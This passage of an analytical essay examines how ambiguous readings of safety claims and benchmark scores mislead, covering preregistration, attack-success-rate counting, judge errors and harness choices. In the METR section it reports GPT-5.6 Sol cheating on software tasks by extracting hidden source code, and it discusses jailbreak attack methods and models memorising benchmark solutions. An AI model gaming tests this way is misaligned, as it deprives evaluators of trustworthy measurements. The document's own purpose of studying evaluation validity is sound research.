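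When a decision binds everyone, a regulator has the strongest claim to choose how a contested term is read, provided that it publishes its reasons and people can appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a similar point about courts and legislatures, where identifiable people must justify their interpretations. But regulators need rules that work across thousands of products, so they tend to prefer what is easy to count, which is the kind of standardised value that worries Nguyen.

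People at risk can correct for this because they know of harms that are hard to count. The lonely man's sister would have objected to a definition of "unsafe" that covered only crime. But people at risk can disagree with each other. Some parents want a chatbot to refuse every question about sex, while a teenager who is afraid she may be pregnant needs an answer. After consulting both, the regulator would still have to choose between two readings or set different rules for different ages. It should also tell the losing side what evidence would reopen the question.

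## Whether the reading must be chosen before the result is known

Some people insist on choosing the reading of a claim before the test, because anyone who has seen the results can pick the reading that suits them. Others reply that the timing makes no difference to what a result supports. If model B gave fewer harmful answers per request than model A, it did so whether the tester chose that reading before or after the test. That is true, but a tester who chose it after seeing the results may have done so because B passed. Someone who hears only about the pass will then think better of B than the full results warrant.

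### Stretching and narrowing a claim

Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino, in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*, describe two ways in which researchers exploit a claim whose meaning nobody has fixed. One is theory stretching, in which a researcher widens the claim to cover results outside its original scope. Susan Rvachew reported in 2021 that three times she had submitted evidence against a theory and the editor had sent her paper to the theory's author, who answered that the theory could stretch to cover her evidence.

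A developer can widen the meaning of a safety claim in the same way. Suppose a developer says a filter stops criminals from getting help, and testers find that criminals still get help but need an hour instead of a minute. If the developer then takes "stops" to include "delays," the finding counts as a success.

In post-hoc precision, a researcher narrows a claim after seeing the result so that the two fit. Suppose she claims that people act more impulsively in neighbourhoods where resources show "variability". This could mean that resources rise and fall over time, or that some blocks always have more than others. She finds the effect only for changes over time. If she then writes as though "variability" had always meant that, readers will take the study as full support for her theory, even though half of what she seemed to predict did not happen.

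Neither change is wrong if the researcher announces it, because people should revise their claims when they learn something. Frankenhuis and colleagues object to making the change silently, but they do not assume that researchers who do so are dishonest. A researcher can easily come to believe that she meant the successful reading from the start. In both examples, the changed claim is compatible with a result that the original ruled out, so it has less testable content but appears better supported.

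### Retreating under challenge

A speaker can also change readings during an argument. Shackel (2005) named this trick after the motte and bailey of a medieval castle. The motte is a fortified mound, and the bailey is the courtyard below it, which is hard to defend. The speaker makes a bold claim. When somebody objects, the speaker retreats to a similar but more modest claim, and may accuse the objector of misrepresenting the original.

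Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as "safe for children", and a critic shows that it gave a twelve-year-old dangerous advice about dieting. The company answers that it meant only "safer than the same model without our filters". If the company then rewrites the advertisement, it has corrected a mistake. If it leaves the advertisement up, parents go on believing that the chatbot is safe for children, even though the company will defend only the weaker claim against critics.

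More testing does not help here, because the modest claim passes the tests. A critic can do better by asking the company, before presenting any evidence, what finding would make it take the advertisement down.

### How often luck supplies a pass

Suppose a developer says that an update has made its chatbot "safer", when in fact the update changed nothing. "Safer" could refer to any of five uses: medical questions, legal questions, homework, coding and companionship. The claim is false on all five readings, but the tests are small, and each has a 0.2 probability of showing an improvement by luck. If the developer names one use in advance, the claim has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer waits for the results, it needs only one pass out of five. When the tests are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

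1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

A pass is therefore much weaker evidence if the developer chose the use afterwards. Suppose the test for a use passes 90% of the time if there is a real improvement in that use and 20% of the time if there is not. A pass on a use named in advance is then 4.5 times as likely if the improvement is real. Now suppose that any real improvement would be in just one of the five uses, and that the developer reports whichever test passes. The probability that at least one test passes is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.96, if there is a real improvement and 0.67 if there is none, so a reported pass is only 1.4 times as likely if the improvement is real. Someone who began with even odds should be 82% confident of a real improvement after the first kind of pass and 59% confident after the second.

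Correlation between the readings usually lowers the 0.67 chance of at least one lucky pass. If all five tests always gave the same result, waiting to choose a reading would gain the developer nothing, and the chance would stay at 0.2. If the tests share one result half the time and are independent the other half, the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, and the chance of at least one pass is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.44.

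A change that improves the result under one reading can worsen it under another. For example, a filter that refuses more questions will probably do better with criminals and worse with patients. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five tests passes every time, though not always the same one. A developer who waits for the results before choosing a reading can then always choose one that passes, although each reading on its own has only a 20% chance.

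### When credit favours ambiguity

The model of credit and effort already described, which explains why hidden ambiguity survives, comes from Frankenhuis and colleagues. In its general form, *p* is the average credit for precise research and *q* the average credit for ambiguous research, while *c*ₚ and *c*ₐ are what each costs in time and effort. Precision pays better only if

*p* − *q* > *c*ₚ − *c*ₐ.

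The model assumes that precise work takes more effort, so the right-hand side is always positive. Precision is therefore never the better choice if ambiguous work earns as much credit on average, and it can be the worse choice even when precise work earns more. In the earlier example, precision brought 0.1 more credit for 0.2 more effort. For precision to become the better choice, readers would have to cut the credit for ambiguous work from 0.6 to less than 0.5, or the effort of precise work would have to fall from 0.3 to less than 0.2.

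Ambiguous work may continue to earn high credit because precision exposes an author to criticism, a pattern Smaldino calls "rewarding ambiguity and penalizing precision". For example, a reviewer can object that a planned sample of 200 is too small only if the proposal includes that number.

The model leaves out what happens when readers notice that an author has quietly changed a claim. In the example, an ambiguous claim gives the author only 0.1 units more credit than a precise one. If readers noticed the change 20% of the time and the author then lost 0.6 units, the average loss would be 0.12, and the precise claim would be the better choice. But readers can notice a change only if they know what the author originally meant, which is a reason to keep a dated record of that meaning even where nobody suspects dishonesty.

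### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

Researchers with no reason to favour any result can still read the same question differently. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team got the same records, covering about 2,000 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain and every referee they had met in their careers. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

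The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest players than for the lightest. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, such as a player's position or height. The teams' expertise, their initial beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods each explained little of the spread.

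Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they see the data, would not have prevented this. Two teams can write different plans in advance that are both defensible.

Two sociologists who reanalysed the data in 2021 blamed the ambiguity of the question, having found at least four readings of it in the teams' reports. Some teams had measured the raw difference in red cards between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned players. Most had looked for discrimination, meaning the difference that remains between players who are alike in position, build and other respects. Others had looked for the combination of factors that best explained red cards, and a few had tried unusual methods to see what they would find.

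The sociologists then chose the discrimination reading and used a computer to run 486 reasonable analyses of it. This is a multiverse analysis, like those of Steegen et al. All 486 estimates were above 1, and about two thirds were statistically significant. The table compares the spread of each set of estimates using the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average. The figure without the two highest teams was recalculated from the published estimates.

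| Estimates | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| Without the two highest teams | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| Ten teams that clearly asked about discrimination | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| 486 computer-run analyses | 1.28 | 0.06 |

More than half of the fall from 0.45 to 0.06 disappears once we drop two extreme teams, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that an unclear question caused the spread. Some of the 486 analyses used no control variables, which means they answered the question about the plain difference, and their estimates fell in the same narrow range. Confusion between the plain difference and discrimination therefore cannot explain much of the disagreement. The rest must have come from teams with the other two readings, or from statistical methods that the computer did not vary. The sociologists could not check this by sorting all 29 teams by reading,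 because most teams never stated which question they were answering.

Agreeing on a reading also does not make the answer right. The data did not include how many minutes each player spent on the pitch, and the sociologists calculated that a fairly weak unmeasured factor of this kind could make the result statistically insignificant. They thought the apparent discrimination would probably vanish with better data.

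Analysts also disagree in this way on questions outside football. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers one claim from each of 100 published studies, and at least five analysts reanalysed each claim. The nearly 500 analysts often reached different conclusions, according to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026).

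Choosing a reading in advance stops a team from picking whichever reading suits its results, but it does not make different teams choose the same one. If several laboratories are to test whether a model is "safe" and compare their answers, someone has to give them all the same reading.

### Registered reports

The best-known evidence about committing in advance comes from registered reports. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that a journal reviews the plan for such a study before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees to publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers may then make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, though they can add exploratory analyses.

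Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Fixing claims in advance should not get credit for the whole gap, because the guarantee of publication could produce it alone. If 44% of all studies came out positive, and ordinary journals published every one of those but only 1 in 30 of the rest, then 96% of their papers would be positive even if no researcher changed a claim. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. Direct repetitions of earlier studies explain a little of the gap, since Scheel and colleagues found that excluding them raises the share of positive registered reports to 50%. O'Mahony (2023) matched registered reports with similar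 ordinary papers in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, and noted that there was still relatively little evidence that the format reduces bias as intended.

Preregistration without a journal's review has a weaker record. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a comparison of ordinary preregistered studies in psychology with similar studies without preregistration. About 68% of the results were positive in each group. Wiseman and Watt suspected that registries work only if somebody scrutinises the plans, and examined a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, whose administrators asked for revisions to almost every plan. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses from that registry, against 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered studies from the same journals and years.

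Parapsychology is a useful field for this comparison because many scientists think it has nothing to discover. If they are right, only about 5% of sound studies should support a hypothesis at the usual threshold of statistical significance. On that assumption, the registered studies came much closer to that figure than the others did, though their 16% is still too high. But researchers chose whether to register, so the two groups may differ in other ways, including the quality of their methods. Watt also helped to found the registry, and she and Wiseman classified the studies themselves.

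None of these comparisons measured how often researchers changed the reading of a claim. Clinical trials give a more direct indication. Wiseman and Watt cite research showing that in about a third of preregistered trials, the main outcome in the published paper differs from the one in the registry. Changing the main outcome usually changes the reading of the claim "the treatment works". Registration lets other people detect such a change, although it does not prevent researchers from making one.

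### Choosing afterwards in the open

A tester sometimes discovers from the results that she chose the wrong reading. Suppose she has recorded that "safe" means "gives no harmful answer", and the model that scores best produces only gibberish. It would be silly to call that model the safest just because it fits the recorded reading. She should report the result on the original reading, explain what was wrong with it and propose a better one. Examples like this are a good reason to let testers choose a reading after seeing the results, if they meet certain conditions.

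Anyone who changes the reading after seeing the results has to tell readers so, and has to apply the new reading to every system in the comparison. Suppose model A gives 40 harmful answers to 1,000 requests and model B gives 30. A's developer then decides that wrong medical advice is a matter of quality, not harm, which removes 15 of A's answers and leaves 25. A now appears to give fewer harmful answers than B. But if 10 of B's 30 answers were also wrong medical advice, the new reading leaves B with 20, which is still fewer than A.

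Finally, she has to test the new reading on new data. In the example of the five uses, waiting gave a useless update a 67% chance of a lucky pass. If the developer must then repeat the successful test with fresh requests, the chance of passing both times is 0.67 × 0.2, or about 13%. That is lower than the 20% for a single test of a use named in advance, so the later choice doesn't make the reader more likely to be misled by luck. The new requests must be independent of the old ones, because rewording the same prompts would mostly reproduce the same luck.

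When new data are slow or impossible to get, as when the evidence is a year of accident reports, the tester can allow for the number of readings she tried by making each test stricter. With five independent readings, each test must let a useless update pass only about 4.4% of the time to keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 20%. This works only if she reports all five, because a reader who does not know about the other four cannot make the correction.

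Choosing a reading before the official test doesn't prevent selective reporting if the developer already knows the result. A company can privately test all five uses in April, then in May register the one that passed for an official test in June. If the official test uses the same requests, the company has still chosen the use by its result, and the registration hides this.

### What to record before testing

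The parapsychology registry has demanding requirements for its records. Researchers must declare whether a study is exploratory or confirmatory. For a confirmatory study, they must also give the rules for excluding data, the exact form of the statistical tests and the result that would count as acceptable evidence. The record becomes public once the registry accepts it, and nobody can alter or withdraw it after testing begins.

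A safety claim needs a few more entries, mainly because its words leave more open. The most important is the estimand, the exact quantity that the tester wants to estimate. The two sociologists thought that vagueness about estimands was what had gone wrong in the football study. A record made before a safety test should contain:

- the sentence under test, word for word, and the reading chosen for it, including the version of the system, the users, the use and the hazard
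- the estimand, including whether it is a rate or a total and what it counts
- the other systems in the comparison and the conditions they will share
- any cut-off, the range of results that will count as borderline, and a result that would refute the claim
- who will judge the answers, how many trials there will be, when testing will stop and which data the testers will leave out
- the other readings the testers considered, and which of them they will also test
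- what the developer and the testers already know from earlier runs
- the date, and how the testers will report any later change

For the claim "model B is safer than model A", the testers might record the estimand as "the share of responses that two out of three nurses judge likely to injure the user, among 5,000 new medical questions from adults". The claim would fail if B's share were equal to or higher than A's. The testers might also record that they will report the total number of harmful answers, and that B passed a smaller test of the same kind in April.

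Most of this fits on a page, and writing it takes far less work than running 5,000 trials. Somebody other than the developer then has to compare the published claim with the record, because public records didn't prevent outcomes from being altered in the clinical trials.

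## How far benchmark results change with the reading

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks and the rule don't fully settle what a score means, so testers still need a written record of the reading. One leading model has scored both 63% and almost 100% on the same benchmark, and other models change rank when testers change how they count. Ambiguity explains some of these differences, while others come from vagueness or mistakes.

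### From a concept to a score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how testers get from a word such as "safety" to a number. They adapt a scheme from the social sciences that has four levels:

1. a broad concept, with all the meanings that people attach to it
2. a precise definition, which specifies what counts as a failure, which harmful goals matter and what an attacker may do
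3. an instrument, made up of a list of requests, a procedure for sending them and a judge (a person or a program) who marks the answers
4. the score that testers get by using the instrument

Defining the concept means choosing a reading. The definition may still have borderline cases, which the judge has to decide. The instrument may also fail to match the definition, because some requests on the list are harmless or the judge marks answers wrongly.

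A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The tester could then measure the rate of unsafe answers perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

They argue that we can meaningfully compare two scores if the quantities being estimated (the estimands) are worth comparing and each score is a valid measurement of its estimand. Their example is a medical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% of those on a new one are alive after three years. If the researchers had counted survivors of the new treatment after only two years, nobody would accept the comparison. A larger trial would not help, because it would only estimate the two mismatched quantities more precisely.

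### One response or 392

Attack success rates often fail the first condition, because "fulfilling" a harmful goal can mean doing so on a single try or on at least one of many tries. Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, while the established method had one.

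The extra tries could produce a gap of this size without any difference in the attacks. If a model fulfils a goal only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent responses fulfils it is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

A model with this 1% chance on every goal would have an attack success rate of 0.01 by one count and 0.98 by the other.

Both counts are legitimate. The rate for a single response better describes the risk for an ordinary user, who usually asks once. A criminal can ask hundreds of times in an afternoon, so the rate for 392 responses is closer to what he could achieve, provided he can recognise the one useful answer among the failures.

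Two systems can also score the same on one measure and very differently on the other. Suppose one model always fulfils 20 of 100 goals and never fulfils the other 80, while a second model fulfils each goal 20% of the time. Both score 0.2 on a single response. If a goal counts as fulfilled when at least one of 49 responses fulfils it, the first model still scores 0.2, but the second scores almost 1. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they reran part of the experiment with 49 responses under each of 49 settings. The rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 was much higher under some settings than others.

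Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how much an attacker could achieve by repetition alone. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 tries per goal. For their baseline, they sent the original requests unaltered but took only one response to each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline had a success rate of 0.31 (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence) and the best method had 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each and got a rate of 0.83.

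They used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable. The result doesn't show what repetition would have achieved in the study by Huang and colleagues, which used a different model and different goals. But most of the other methods scored below 0.6 on this model, which suggests that they did worse than asking again.

These differences come from ambiguity, since two testers could agree about every response and still report 0.01 and 0.98. Authors can prevent this confusion by stating how many responses they allowed per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many authors do not define their success rates clearly and often leave the calculation out of their published code.

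### Faulty lists and faulty judges

Testers who agree on what to measure can still measure it badly. The 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues were supposed to be ones that a model could not answer without breaking the usage policies of large AI companies. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not break those policies under any reasonable interpretation. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

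Including the two allowed requests was a plain error. The seven borderline ones are a problem of vagueness, and the testers could have reported the score with and without them. A model could comply with nine of the ten requests without clearly breaking the policy, yet Chu and colleagues presented success rates above 0.8 in this category as a sign that attacks had overcome OpenAI's ban.

A judge's mistakes can make two equally safe systems look different, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge marks 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so it reports harmful-answer rates of 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. The two middle columns of the table follow from these figures.

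| System | True rate | Harmful answers the judge flags | Harmless answers the judge flags | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 76% | 16% | 0.46 |
| Y | 0.50 | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |

The measured rate is the true rate of harmful answers times the share of them the judge flags, plus the rate of harmless answers times the share of those it flags. For Y, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. A tester who knows the judge's two error rates can recover the true rate by calculating (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50.

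The scores for X and Y are both wrong estimates of the same quantity, so the gap between them does not come from different readings, and a better judge would bring them together. The rates for one response and for 392 responses would still differ under a better judge, because they measure different quantities.

One study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite found that two automated judges often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models. To correct such errors, people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each system separately, which studies rarely do.

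### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model cheats, testers have to decide whether it has completed the task. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon" on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

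METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, which is the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
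| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is more than twenty times as long.

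The top and bottom rows correspond to two readings of "complete". One measures how long a task Sol will complete within the rules, and the other how long a task it will complete by any means. An employer who wants working software needs the first, because a model that can steal the answers to a test may be unable to do a seven-week job for which no answers exist. But 11.3 hours may understate what Sol could do within the rules, because when it cheats, we do not learn whether it could have solved the task honestly.

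Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

Choosing a reading would not make the result precise. Even with METR's usual method, the top of the confidence interval is eight times the bottom. The estimate also depends on whether METR caught all the cheating, and any attempt it missed is simply an error. The phrase "strategies that the task forbids" is probably vague too, because instructions seldom anticipate every shortcut. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

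### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how few moves the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

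The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, but the table compares the harnesses at the same level.

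| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At every effort level that ARC Prize tested, the score with the Provider Adapter is at least 35 points higher than with the Standard harness. The effort level changes the score a lot with the Standard harness but very little with the Provider Adapter.

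According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built for it. Neither score is a mistake, but "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" doesn't specify the harness, much as "safe" doesn't specify the users or the hazard, so it has no definite value until someone names the harness.

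OpenAI had already argued for the second kind of test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI recommends these settings because its own products use them, which is a good reason if the question is how Sol performs in those products. But the company also benefits from the higher score, and its experiment did not show how much similar settings would help its competitors.

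Journalists then mixed the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW published it too. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Both numbers are correct, but concluding that the whole difference lies in the models equivocates on "score". Astra's improvement on the Standard harness is still very large. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

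"Better than humans" is ambiguous here too. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because every game may have someone who can solve it, even if most people fail some games or need many moves. A model that scores 60% is better than the average tester but falls short of what people can do collectively.

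### Finishing a job or getting most of the way

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 long computer jobs, such as submitting an expense claim when the receipts and bank records are in different programs. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. An automatic check awards credit for each job at about 27 checkpoints on average. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives formulas for its two scores. If *s*ᵢ is the credit for job *i*, from 0 to 1, and there are *N* jobs, then

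partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

full-completion score = 100 × (number of jobs with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*.

An agent that earned 90% of the credit on every job would have a partial score of 90 and a full-completion score of 0.

The table gives some results from June 2026, together with a newer one from August that appears in *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

| Model | Full completion | Partial |
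|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max (August) | 21.2% | 53.3% |

Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 on full completion but is slightly behind on partial credit. Qwen-CUA-Max and Opus 4.8 swap places in the same way. Both reversals involve small differences in full completion. The 0.6-point gap between Qwen-CUA-Max and Opus 4.8 is less than one job out of 108, and Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 is fewer than six jobs. The figures support only the conclusion that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 make about equal progress and that Opus 4.7 probably finishes more jobs.

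"Better at computer work" could mean a higher score for finishing tasks or a higher score for partial progress. A company that submits expense claims without checking them needs an agent that finishes the job, while a company whose staff check and complete every claim may care more about partial progress.

"Completes the job" is also vague. A job that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints may be a borderline case, depending on which checkpoint it misses. The full-completion score counts all such jobs as incomplete, which is the strictest possible cut-off. Testers who have the credit for each job could also report how many jobs earn at least 90% or 95% credit, to see whether the ranking depends on the cut-off.

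Later papers vary the test in other ways. *RSIAgent* reports results for 82 jobs that run offline instead of all 108, and counts one of them as zero after its setup failed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent type commands to the computer, while most of the official comparisons rely on clicking and typing in ordinary programs. Each result is legitimate, but they measure different things and should not be ranked together as "OSWorld 2.0".

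*LongHorizon-Harness* also uses the same model to do the jobs and to grade the parts that need a model's judgement. This could introduce error as well as ambiguity, because models sometimes score their own answers too highly. Any effect on the total score is probably small, since this grading makes up only about 12% of it.

### When a correct answer fails

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that programmers wrote to accompany the original human solution.

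OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insist on details of the solution that the description leaves open.
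- In 18.8%, the tests check for functions that the description never asks for.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

In one problem, the model must write a program that draws diagrams of code to show the type of each variable. The hidden tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", which the description does not mention. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another problem, the original programmers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fail even after fixing the fault described.

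The description of the diagram problem seems to be general rather than ambiguous. It leaves the function's name open, as "aunt" leaves open the side of the family, so a solution with any name satisfies it. No reading of the other description includes the two missing faults. In both cases the benchmark is in error, because it marks a correct answer as wrong. OpenAI does say that many descriptions in an earlier version of the benchmark had several valid interpretations, of which the tests covered only one. If a description really had two readings, the fair remedy would be to rewrite it or to accept solutions that fit either.

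The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, which were unusually hard. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If faulty tests rejected correct solutions to all 82, a model that did everything the descriptions asked would score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so in that case better programming could have raised it by only about three points.

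A model can score higher if it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to pass. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", but the description did not. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. A higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming ability.

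OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, then recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### How often benchmarks define what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened them for relevance, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those papers and kept 445.

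Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. They gave "harmlessness" as an example. So only about 41% of the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues recommend stating a definition even if others dispute it, so that readers know which one the score reflects.

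Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The other 84% could have treated a gap as small as the one between Opus 4.8 and Qwen-CUA-Max as meaningful without checking whether it was due to chance.

These counts also depend on vague terms, since there are presumably borderline cases of a "contested" definition. Two experts who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

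Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at 210 benchmarks for safety in particular. They classified each one by the risks it covers, how it expresses risk as a number, and how it connects that number to harm in the world. Their main counts were:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only known risks with known triggers | 170 | 81% |
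| Rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Use single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and say the exact counts are only indicative, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Most safety benchmarks report how often a model fails on a fixed list of single requests, so a reader who takes the score as a measure of "safety" reads it much more broadly than the test supports.

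Yu and colleagues also show how a benchmark's failure rate can mislead someone trying to estimate the amount of harm. Claude 3 Haiku refused 85% of test requests about violence or extremism and 81% of those about sexual content, so it looks about equally safe on both. But requests about sexual content were more than seven times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of those requests gives about 1.2 unrefused requests about violence or extremism per 1,000 requests of all kinds, and 11.5 about sexual content. People who share such conversations may not be typical users, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

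Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of cases. But far more teenagers use ChatGPT, and Yu and colleagues put monthly interactions at 46,200 for OpenAI's model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. After allowing for severity and for how far the answers fell short, they estimated that the total potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times as large. Since that model had about 20 times as many interactions, its estimated harm per interaction was about a third lower. These figures rest on assumptions about how often teenagers use each chatbot, and on an automated judge that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 answers. They do not count actual injuries. For a parent choosing between the two chatbots, the relevant figure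 is harm per interaction, which favours OpenAI's model on these estimates, while for a health official with time to work with only one company, it is the total, which favours starting with OpenAI.

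## What developers' safety statements say

Developers almost always draw a conclusion from the benchmark scores they publish. They claim that a model has or has not reached a dangerous level of skill, that the remaining risk is low, or that the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in three different ways within four weeks.

### "Cannot rule out"

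OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development as well.

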